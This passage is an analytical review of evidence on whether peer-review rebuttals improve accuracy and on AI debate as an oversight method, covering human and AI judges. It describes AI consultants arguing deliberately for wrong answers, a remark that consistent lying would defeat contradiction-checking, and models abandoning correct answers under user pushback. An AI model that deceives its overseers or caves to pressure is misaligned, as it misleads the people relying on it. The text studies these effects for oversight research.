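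Another approach is to improve the review before the authors see it, so that there is more to discuss. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They selected about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive suggestions from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a review was submitted, the system pointed out vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could ignore the suggestions, and the authors and area chairs never saw them.

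In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Without the suggestion, the authors would have used part of their rebuttal to point to their own table.

Among reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. The later discussions were also slightly longer. Authors wrote an average of 855 words in response to reviews selected for suggestions and 807 to the others, and reviewers' replies averaged 116 and 110 words. Both differences were statistically significant, and the reviews were selected at random, so the suggestions must have caused them. Authors wrote even more (896 words) to reviewers who had revised their reviews, but those reviewers had chosen to revise and were probably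 more conscientious to begin with.

Length is a crude measure of engagement, and Thakkar and colleagues don't report whether more reviewers replied or whether anyone answered more of the points. The suggestions had a small effect on scores. During the rebuttal period, 31.7% of reviewers who received them changed at least one score, compared with 30.6% of those who didn't, and no significance test is given. If the first figure covers only reviewers who actually received suggestions, it leaves out 2,692 whose reviews were good enough to need none, so the two groups would not be strictly comparable.

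ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, not a significant difference. The suggestions could still have improved decisions without changing the acceptance rate, if better papers had replaced worse ones, but the trial did not measure which papers deserved acceptance.

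## ICML 2023 and ICLR 2026: do rebuttals make judgments more accurate?

If rebuttals mostly correct mistakes, final scores should agree better than initial scores with proxies for a paper's quality, such as its authors' ranking, its later citations or a second committee's verdict. ICLR 2026 allows a different check because its organizers discarded the changed scores and had new area chairs decide without them.

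### Authors' private rankings at ICML 2023

On 26 January 2023, just after the ICML deadline, Su, Zhang and colleagues asked everyone with several submissions to rank them by quality, and promised that the rankings would not affect decisions (*Analysis of the ICML 2023 Ranking Data*, 2024). They received rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. The survey closed on 10 February, about a month before the rebuttals, so authors weren't just repeating what reviewers had told them.

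The researchers then compared each author's highest-ranked paper with the lowest-ranked one.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuttal | 4.80 | 4.50 | 0.30 |
| Average rise | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| After the rebuttal | 5.03 | 4.70 | 0.33 |

Su and colleagues report that scores were more likely to rise for the papers their authors ranked highest, but their figures give the average rise, not how often scores rose. The rebuttal period widened the score gap between the papers authors ranked best and worst by about a tenth. We would expect correction to have this effect, since authors knew something about their papers that reviewers had partly missed, and scores moved slightly towards the authors' rankings.

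The effect is tiny, though. Papers had about three reviews each, so 0.03 points per review amounts to one extra point for every 11 papers. Authors' least favorite papers rose nearly nine tenths as much as their favorites, so most of the increase was unrelated to which paper the author thought was better. Su and colleagues give no significance test for the difference between the two increases, and it could be due to chance.

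A gap of 0.03 could also arise in several ways without any correction. The highest-ranked papers started with higher scores, and at ICLR 2025 the papers whose averages rose had also started higher. Comparing papers with the same initial score would account for this, but the published averages don't make that comparison. Some papers also received late reviews, since the average number of reviews per paper grew from 3.08 to 3.29 over the rebuttal period. A new reviewer who agrees with the author will move the average without any reviewer changing their mind.

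Withdrawals could also explain part of the difference. Eventually, 16% of the lowest-ranked papers were withdrawn or desk-rejected (rejected by the organizers on procedural grounds), compared with 9% of the highest-ranked. If the averages include those papers with unchanged scores, the remaining papers' scores rose by about 0.25 and 0.24 points, and half of the difference disappears.

### Did authors just argue harder for their favorites?

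If authors put more effort into the rebuttals for their favorite papers, persuasion alone could explain the wider gap.

Su and colleagues checked this by counting words and replies. For accepted papers, authors wrote an average of 256 words for their highest-ranked papers and 229 for their lowest-ranked. For rejected papers, the averages were 314 and 280. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.06), and neither were the differences in the number of replies (p = 0.05 and 0.06).

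This is less reassuring than it sounds. All four comparisons point in the same direction, and authors wrote about 12% more words for their favorites in both groups. Splitting the papers into accepted and rejected also makes each test less sensitive. Combining the two word-count tests by Fisher's method, which treats them as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.04, so authors probably did write a little more for the papers they preferred. Word counts also don't show whether the author ran a new experiment or rushed the reply on the last evening.

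Authors' rankings of their own papers are a noisy guide to quality. When two coauthors ranked the same pair of papers, they disagreed 26 to 31% of the time. Only 30% of authors answered the survey. Discussants of the study pointed out that authors may favor papers on which they are first author, and that professors may favor those of students about to graduate. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Rejoinder* that this is a real concern where rankings count towards decisions. It is less of a concern for 2023, when authors had nothing to gain, although they could still have favored a weak paper because they were fond of it. ICML 2026 used scores adjusted by authors' rankings in its decisions, alongside a randomized experiment that the researchers planned to report later in the year.

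### What the rankings could still add after the rebuttal

The ICML data also allow a less direct test, which uses a method called the Isotonic Mechanism. It takes an author's scores and changes them as little as possible until they fit the author's ranking. If $y$ is the list of original scores and $r$ the adjusted one, it solves

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i (y_i-r_i)^2\quad\text{so that}\quad r_{\pi(1)}\ge r_{\pi(2)}\ge\dots\ge r_{\pi(n)},$$

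where $\pi(1)$ is the paper the author ranks first. Suppose four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second. The method averages the two scores that are out of order, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

To see whether this helps, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random and measured how far its original and adjusted scores were from the average of the paper's other reviews.

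| Average squared error | Initial scores | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's score | 2.57 | 2.20 |
| The same score, adjusted to authors' rankings | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| Improvement from the rankings | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The first column is good evidence that the rankings are informative, since rankings from authors who had seen no reviews helped predict what independent reviewers would think.

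The rankings added 30% less after the rebuttal than before it. This may be because authors had by then told the reviewers much of what they knew. But reviewers had also read one another's reviews, and if they simply moved closer together, any method would have less error of this kind to remove. The error is measured against the other reviewers' opinions, so it no longer measures accuracy once reviewers have influenced one another. The drop is therefore compatible with correction but is only weak evidence for it.

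### Later citations

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) followed 1,527 of the ranked papers for 16 months. The papers that authors had ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they had ranked lowest, and this held when self-citations were excluded. Citations partly measure fashion, but the result is some evidence that the rankings reflect more than authors' fondness for certain papers.

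The same study comes close to the comparison we want, because it also sorted papers by their initial and final scores. For each author with at least two accepted papers, it compared the citations of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. It did the same for rejected papers.

| Average citations | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
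| Sorted by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Sorted by initial score | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Sorted by final score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Final scores did somewhat better than initial scores among accepted papers, with a gap of 7.9 citations rather than 5.4, but slightly worse among rejected papers. None of the four score-based gaps is statistically significant, and the study doesn't test whether final scores did better than initial ones. Google Scholar's citation counts show the same pattern, but they cover largely the same papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

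A few highly cited papers dominate averages like these. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was in the low-scoring group both before and after the rebuttal. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper alone adds at least 3.5 citations to the group's average, more than the apparent improvement from initial to final scores. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 14 had their author's highest score before the rebuttal and 14 had it afterwards. The number with their author's lowest score rose from 6 to 8.

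Even with more data, comparing initial and final scores would be unfair, because area chairs use final scores to decide which papers to accept. Looking only at accepted papers hides much of what the final scores got right, because it excludes the papers that low final scores helped to reject. Looking at all papers would instead credit final scores for citations they helped cause, because acceptance brings a paper attention.

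### A second committee at NeurIPS 2021

A second committee avoids that problem, since the first committee's decision can't influence its opinion. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS 2021 sent 882 papers to two separate committees of reviewers and area chairs. Authors replied to each set of reviews, and neither committee knew that the other existed.

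If rebuttals remove mistakes that one committee happened to make, the two committees' average scores should agree more afterwards. The correlation between them barely rose, from 0.575 for initial scores to 0.586 for final scores.

It helps to translate this into noise. Suppose each committee's average is the sum of something both committees would recognize in the paper, with variance $V_q$, and an independent error, with variance $V_e$. The correlation is then

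$$r=\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{V_e}{V_q}=\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Noise relative to signal fell from 0.739 to 0.706, or about 4%. Adding a fifth independent reviewer to a panel of four would cut it by 20%, so by this measure the rebuttals and discussions together helped about as much as a fifth of an extra reviewer. The drop may also be due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence available, and I would expect it to disappoint anyone who defends rebuttals on grounds of accuracy.

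However, it can miss some gains in accuracy. If both committees doubted a paper because of the same missing experiment, and the authors supplied it to both, both would become more accurate without agreeing any more than before.

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues) also reports that 50 papers had authors who commented only on the copy with the higher scores, and that some authors told the organizers they would write a detailed reply only for that copy. This would push the two copies' final scores apart and hide some of the benefit of rebuttals, although 50 papers are under 6% of the sample.

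Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment. The organizers had picked the duplicated papers at random, so they shouldn't have been worse than the others, and the difference remains significant after allowing for two copies of one paper tending to get the same decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that authors' changed behavior may explain the difference. If so, effort in a rebuttal does persuade committees to accept papers, but the nearly unchanged correlation gives little sign that the acceptances went to the right papers.

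When the two committees had disagreed about a paper, the organizers later showed area chairs what the other committee had written. The area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A rebuttal doesn't help the committee that missed the flaw, because the authors have no reason to mention it.

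### The ICLR 2026 leak

A data leak at ICLR 2026 put reviewers under pressure that had nothing to do with argument. On the morning of 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, the organizers learned that a bug in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but by then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference, and the data were circulating online.

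Reports of collusion between authors and reviewers followed. Outsiders also harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. That afternoon the organizers froze the review forms. Early the next day they found that one user had posted reviewers' identities in public comments on 600 papers.

The organizers couldn't tell which score changes were honest, because people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided the workload would be unreasonable. Instead, by the night of 28 November, they had restored every review and score from the start of the discussion and assigned every paper a new area chair. The reset erased honest corrections along with any changes made under pressure.

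The new area chairs had until 6 January to read the original reviews and any discussion. ICLR asked them to infer the outcome a normal discussion would have produced. For hard cases, they could consult the two colleagues in their assigned group of three. They thus judged each paper after reading both sides' arguments and without first scoring it themselves, though they could see the reviewers' initial scores.

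In their March 2026 retrospective, the organizers wrote, without giving figures, that acceptance had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. They took this to suggest that the approach had worked.

Even if the finding is correct, it can't show that the right papers were accepted. Suppose 100 papers each have an average initial score of 5. In a normal year, area chairs accept the 30 whose authors answered the objections best. In another year, they ignore the rebuttals and pick 30 by taste. The acceptance rate at that score is 30% in both years, but the two sets might have only nine or ten papers in common.

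The finding might even be a bad sign, because acceptance would have tracked reviewers' opinions very closely if the new area chairs had skipped the discussions and followed the initial scores. At ICLR 2025, score changes moved about 6% of submissions into the top 30% and as many out of it. The overall acceptance pattern could look normal even if area chairs got all of those cases wrong.

### What outsiders can tell about the reset

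Nobody outside the conference seems to have published an analysis of the reset. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests whether the same score led to the same decision in different fields at ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Decisions were not quite consistent across fields over the six years, since knowing a paper's topic improved predictions of acceptance even when the score and year were known ($p = 0.018$).

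For 2026 alone, they compared acceptance rates across 47 topics, using papers with scores close to 5. The median difference between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. Much of that could be chance, since topics with 100 such papers each would typically differ by four or five points even if area chairs treated them identically. Still, in the six-year result, a steady overall pattern hides differences in which papers get in.

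Xu and colleagues also found that the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points between 2024 and 2026, depending on the field. They suggest changes in reviewers, submissions or policy as possible causes. The reset may be another if their 2026 scores are the restored ones, which never received the usual increase of about 0.3 points. Even then, the fall wouldn't show that area chairs made allowance for the lost increases, because accepting a similar share of papers from a pool with lower scores lowers the threshold whether or not anyone reads the rebuttals.

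A better test would use copies of the site from before 27 November, if anyone kept them. Researchers could compare papers with the same initial scores and see whether the new area chairs were more likely to accept those whose reviewers had already raised a score. If so, the area chairs had reached roughly the same judgment from the transcripts as the reviewers had. But some of those early increases may have come from bribes or threats, so the researchers would also need to check whether the result held for papers outside the leaked set.

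## Human judges in AI debates: how often they are corrected and how often misled

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how many wrong judgments a debate corrects and how many right ones it turns wrong.

In early experiments, debate did not help human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer about a passage they had not read in full. The arguments did not make them more accurate. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Results improved once debaters could quote from a text that the judge never saw. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges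 were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy, though the two schemes did equally well when GPT-4 argued. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and human judges, who were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it.

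The judges in these later experiments had few prior beliefs to correct. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge's opening estimate was within five points of 50% in 91% of debates. A reviewer who has misread a paper, by contrast, already holds a view that someone has to talk them out of. Three more recent studies recorded what people thought before they heard any argument.

### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

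Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, each of whom judged a single debate or consultancy. The topics were ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they thought the technology existed, then chose between two more specific statements. The researchers kept right and wrong answers to the first question roughly balanced in each experiment, dropping some participants at random where necessary.

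For example, the US government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think the government only funded research into them. In the debate on this question, one side pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

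Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. It had no hidden text to quote from, so its only advantage over the judges was greater knowledge.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
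| Right answers that became wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Discernment (difference between the two rates) | 25 points | −3 points |

Judges' accuracy rose significantly with debate (p = .028) and did not change significantly with consultancy. Debate did better because judges who were initially right rarely changed their minds after a debate but often did after hearing a consultant. It did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy did.

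The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, which left more errors to fix. At the same rates of change, judges who started at 51% would have gained about 12 points.

Two other groups also read debates alone before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 judges in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, but neither gain was significant on its own. Across all 324 judges, 58 of 167 wrong answers became right (35%) and 25 of 157 right answers became wrong (16%), giving a discernment of 19 points and an accuracy gain of 10 points. The pooled effect is smaller, but the evidence that it is real is stronger, because an imbalance of 58 to 25 would be very unlikely by chance.

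A wrong general belief did not seem to make errors harder to fix. In the group of 92, judges with the wrong general belief corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers, and those with the right one corrected 6 of 18. Carro and colleagues stress that judges with the wrong belief gained more (24 points against 9), but that is mostly because they started with more wrong answers. They still ended with only 44% correct, which is below chance.

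The choice of topics may have made the honest side's job easier. For all ten technologies, the true position is that the thing exists or has happened. One good example, such as Concorde, can establish that, while the other side has to deny the example or explain it away. Many disputes that matter for oversight, such as whether a proof has a gap, have no comparable example.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer related questions. They showed 89 people a debate on one statement and then asked about another on the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

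### Confidence, votes and discussion

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised their confidence less, from 58 to 68.

Judges' confidence after reading a debate was some guide to their accuracy. Overall, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of 75 or more. A supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the rest for further checking. However, raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and only 28% of judgments met it.

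Carro and colleagues then tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three after the fact, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any human arrangement. Both increases amount to only two more correct groups.

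The groups gained 19 points although their members had gained only about 13, which is roughly what arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=p^2(3-2p).$$

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, raising $p$ from 45% to 58% raises the chance that the majority is right from 43% to 62%. Voting amplifies the judges' individual tendency, so it helps only if the typical judge is right more than half the time. Among groups where most members held the wrong general belief, only 42% had a correct majority even after the debate.

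Discussion didn't make the judges more accurate. In one experiment, small groups of judges talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Six people changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, while average confidence rose by another five points. Physicians and reviewers also converge when they confer, but they don't clearly become more accurate.

### AI judges of the same debates

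The AI results are more mixed than the study's title, which states that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. The table covers the five commercial models, which judged nearly every debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped.

| AI judge | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
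| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, although four of the five models had a discernment of more than 20 points, at least as good as the human judges'. They gained little because they already knew most of the answers, so abandoning even a small share of their right answers could cancel out the corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 10% of its right answers, about the same share as the 92 human judges, and lost 6 points of accuracy. The human judges would have lost accuracy too, by about 4 points, if they had started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates. The models' correction rates are rough because they started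 with few wrong answers.

Three small open-weight models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, the only significant drop of the three. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so it largely chose whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar problem.

To get AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers used prompts that told them what to believe about the technology. Among judges given the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompts told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if given strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model balanced those two instructions.

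AI judges also discussed the debates in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

Minorities with the right belief gave way more often than minorities with the wrong one.

| Share of minority judges that gave way | Right belief | Wrong belief |
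|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones when all the judges are alike. That would be a problem for debate, which relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. The evidence is weak, though. For the three-copy panels, the difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The reversal in mixed panels was clear only with seven judges. The mixed panels also started out about 10 points more accurate, so some of their judges may have only weakly held the wrong belief that the prompt gave them.

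### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a topic people care about, using 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited web sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

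Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
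| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% → 55.9% | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 59.3% → 64.3% | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mainstream judges and skeptics equally, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. This is why debate's advantage over consultancy, which they emphasize, was bigger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not significant). Mainstream judges who were right gave in to a consultant arguing for a false answer 61% of the time, and skeptics 39%. People who distrust official sources may also be slower to trust an AI system that cites them, though the study didn't test this.

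As in the technology debates, judges corrected a similar share of their wrong answers under both schemes, 45% with debate and 46% with consultancy. They abandoned 15% of their right answers with debate, about half the 31% they abandoned with consultancy. Discernment was 30 points with debate and 15 with consultancy.

Those consultancy figures include cases where the consultant agreed with the judge. When the two disagreed, judges adopted the consultant's answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Despite this respectable discernment of 24 points, accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because judges started with the right answer in 140 of the 223 sessions and so far more of them could be misled than corrected.

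The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges started at almost the same accuracy, so they didn't know noticeably more, but they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. This selection may account for part of debate's advantage over consultancy. It doesn't undermine the 6.9-point gain, which compares the same judges before and after.

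Judges who were confidently wrong were harder to correct. In debates, judges who had rated their confidence below 40 gave up wrong answers 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had rated it above 70. In Carro and colleagues' study, gains were about 4 points larger among less confident judges, but the difference wasn't significant.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how well confidence matched accuracy, using the Brier score. If a judge gives an answer the probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score over $n$ judgments is

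$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

As a judge, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates on these claims, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% when its prompt described a human judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs. GPT-4o was also the debater, so the experiment did not test a weak judge supervising a stronger model.

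### When people know that the AI is usually right

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a deliberately harsh test. People mostly use AI systems that they know are right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Its answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, were right 75% of the time.

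In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy across both groups rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time. The group that read the arguments ended at 73% and the other at 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

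Reading both arguments did make people defer less to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured belief in the model's answer in log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and found that it rose on average by 1.07 for people who had read both arguments and by 1.60 for those who had not. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 74% with the first shift and 83% with the second. The first shift is about as large as the model's record justified. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. The p-value for that comparison was below .001, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, so it needs repeating.

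Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lied consistently.

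In the second study, 106 paid freelancers had more time and could use the internet. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the model's answer and reasoning first, and half also received a list of research questions the model had written to help them check the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

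After doing their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor evidence for what one already believes. A participant might check three of the model's claims, find them true, and trust its conclusion more, although the mistake is in a fourth.

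The questions could also explain the errors. Ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, the same as everyone else. If the model tended to fail where online sources are misleading, people would have answered those questions wrong even without a bias towards it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the groups on only the questions the model got wrong.

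### Why debate helped in two studies and not the third

In all three studies, hearing the case for both answers made people less likely to accept an AI system's wrong answer. The overall results differ partly because the AI systems were wrong at different rates. Consultants in the studies by Carro and Rahman argued for the wrong answer half the time, so rejecting their answer was often correct. The model in Recchia's studies was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If reading both arguments had raised accuracy on those questions by 16 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would have risen by 4 points. That is the difference between 69% and 73%, which the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

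The arguments in Recchia's first study were also not a full debate, because neither side answered the other. Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from arguments in that form. In the other two studies, the debaters had three rounds to reply, but replies help only if the judge waits for them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a third of the judges' mistakes came in debates that the judge ended after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond to the new view.

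The studies also had different standards for success. Recchia and colleagues compared their schemes with letting people consult a model that argues for the answer it has chosen. They knew of no published test in which an oversight scheme had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model. In their first study they also asked whether people did better than the model alone, and the technology debates would have failed that test badly. In Carro's study, people who had read a debate chose the right statement 59% of the time, while the five commercial models chose it 85 to 93% of the time without a debate. Anyone who could trust those models would have done better to ask them directly. Debate is meant for cases where that trust is missing, and a consultant who may be lying is the fairer comparison there.

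The gains from debate in the other two studies are not directly comparable because the judges started from different levels of accuracy. Rahman's judges gained 6.9 points and Carro's gained 16, or 10 in the pooled data, yet Rahman's had the higher discernment. If Rahman's judges had started at 41% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates, they would have gained about 20 points. By the same calculation, debate would stop helping judges who started at about 69% in the pooled technology data, or 75% in the COVID-19 data. However, more accurate judges may keep their right answers more often, as GPT-5.2 did when it started at 85% and abandoned only 2 of 168 right answers.

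## AI models as judges: how they respond to rebuttals and to trained debaters

The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments read two opposing cases together, but a reviewer reading a rebuttal has already given a judgment that one interested party now disputes. Researchers can put an AI model in the reviewer's position and also show it the same two arguments side by side, to see how much being in that position affects its judgment.

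### Giving way to a follow-up

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tried both with eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three of Meta's Llama models. Each model answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. The researchers picked questions on which another model disagreed and used that model's reasoning as the counterargument. About half of the original answers were right. When the original answer was wrong, the counterargument always supported the right one, so every switch was either a correction or a new mistake.

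In the conversational version, the model received the counterargument as a user's reply and chose again. In the side-by-side version, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and picked the more accurate one. The researchers also tried shorter and more casual replies. These are the averages over the eight models.

| How the counterargument arrived | Answers that changed | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Discernment |
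|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 points |
| Reply with full reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 points |
| Reply with half the reasoning | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18 points |
| Reply with only an answer | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 points |
| "The answer should be…" | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 points |

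Models abandoned 45% of their right answers when a user presented the full counterargument, and 31% when they saw the two answers together. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B (80% against 43%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (24% against 13%). GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern (27% against 36%). The conversational version mostly made models more likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. Because it also led them to correct more wrong answers, discernment fell by only about four points.

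The blunt reply "The answer should be…" changed 85% of answers, while the formal reply that also gave an answer without a reason changed 24%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual assertiveness. But only the formal replies included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account, so some models may have treated the blunt reply as an instruction to follow.

Every kind of challenge raised accuracy here, but only because half of the original answers were wrong. By the break-even formula, $c/(c+m)$, a model would lose accuracy if it started out right more than 64% of the time in the side-by-side version, or more than 55% of the time with the blunt reply. A model that started at 80% and was challenged on every question would end at about 66% with the side-by-side version, 57% after full replies and 38% after blunt ones. These estimates are probably too pessimistic,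 because the test used only questions on which models disagreed, and models may change their answers less often on easier questions.

The models' responses depended partly on the quality of the argument. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 cases. When a model changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher on average than the model's own reasoning. When it didn't, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. These differences are small compared with the spread between cases, which was about 7 points.

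### AI reviewers and rebuttals written to persuade

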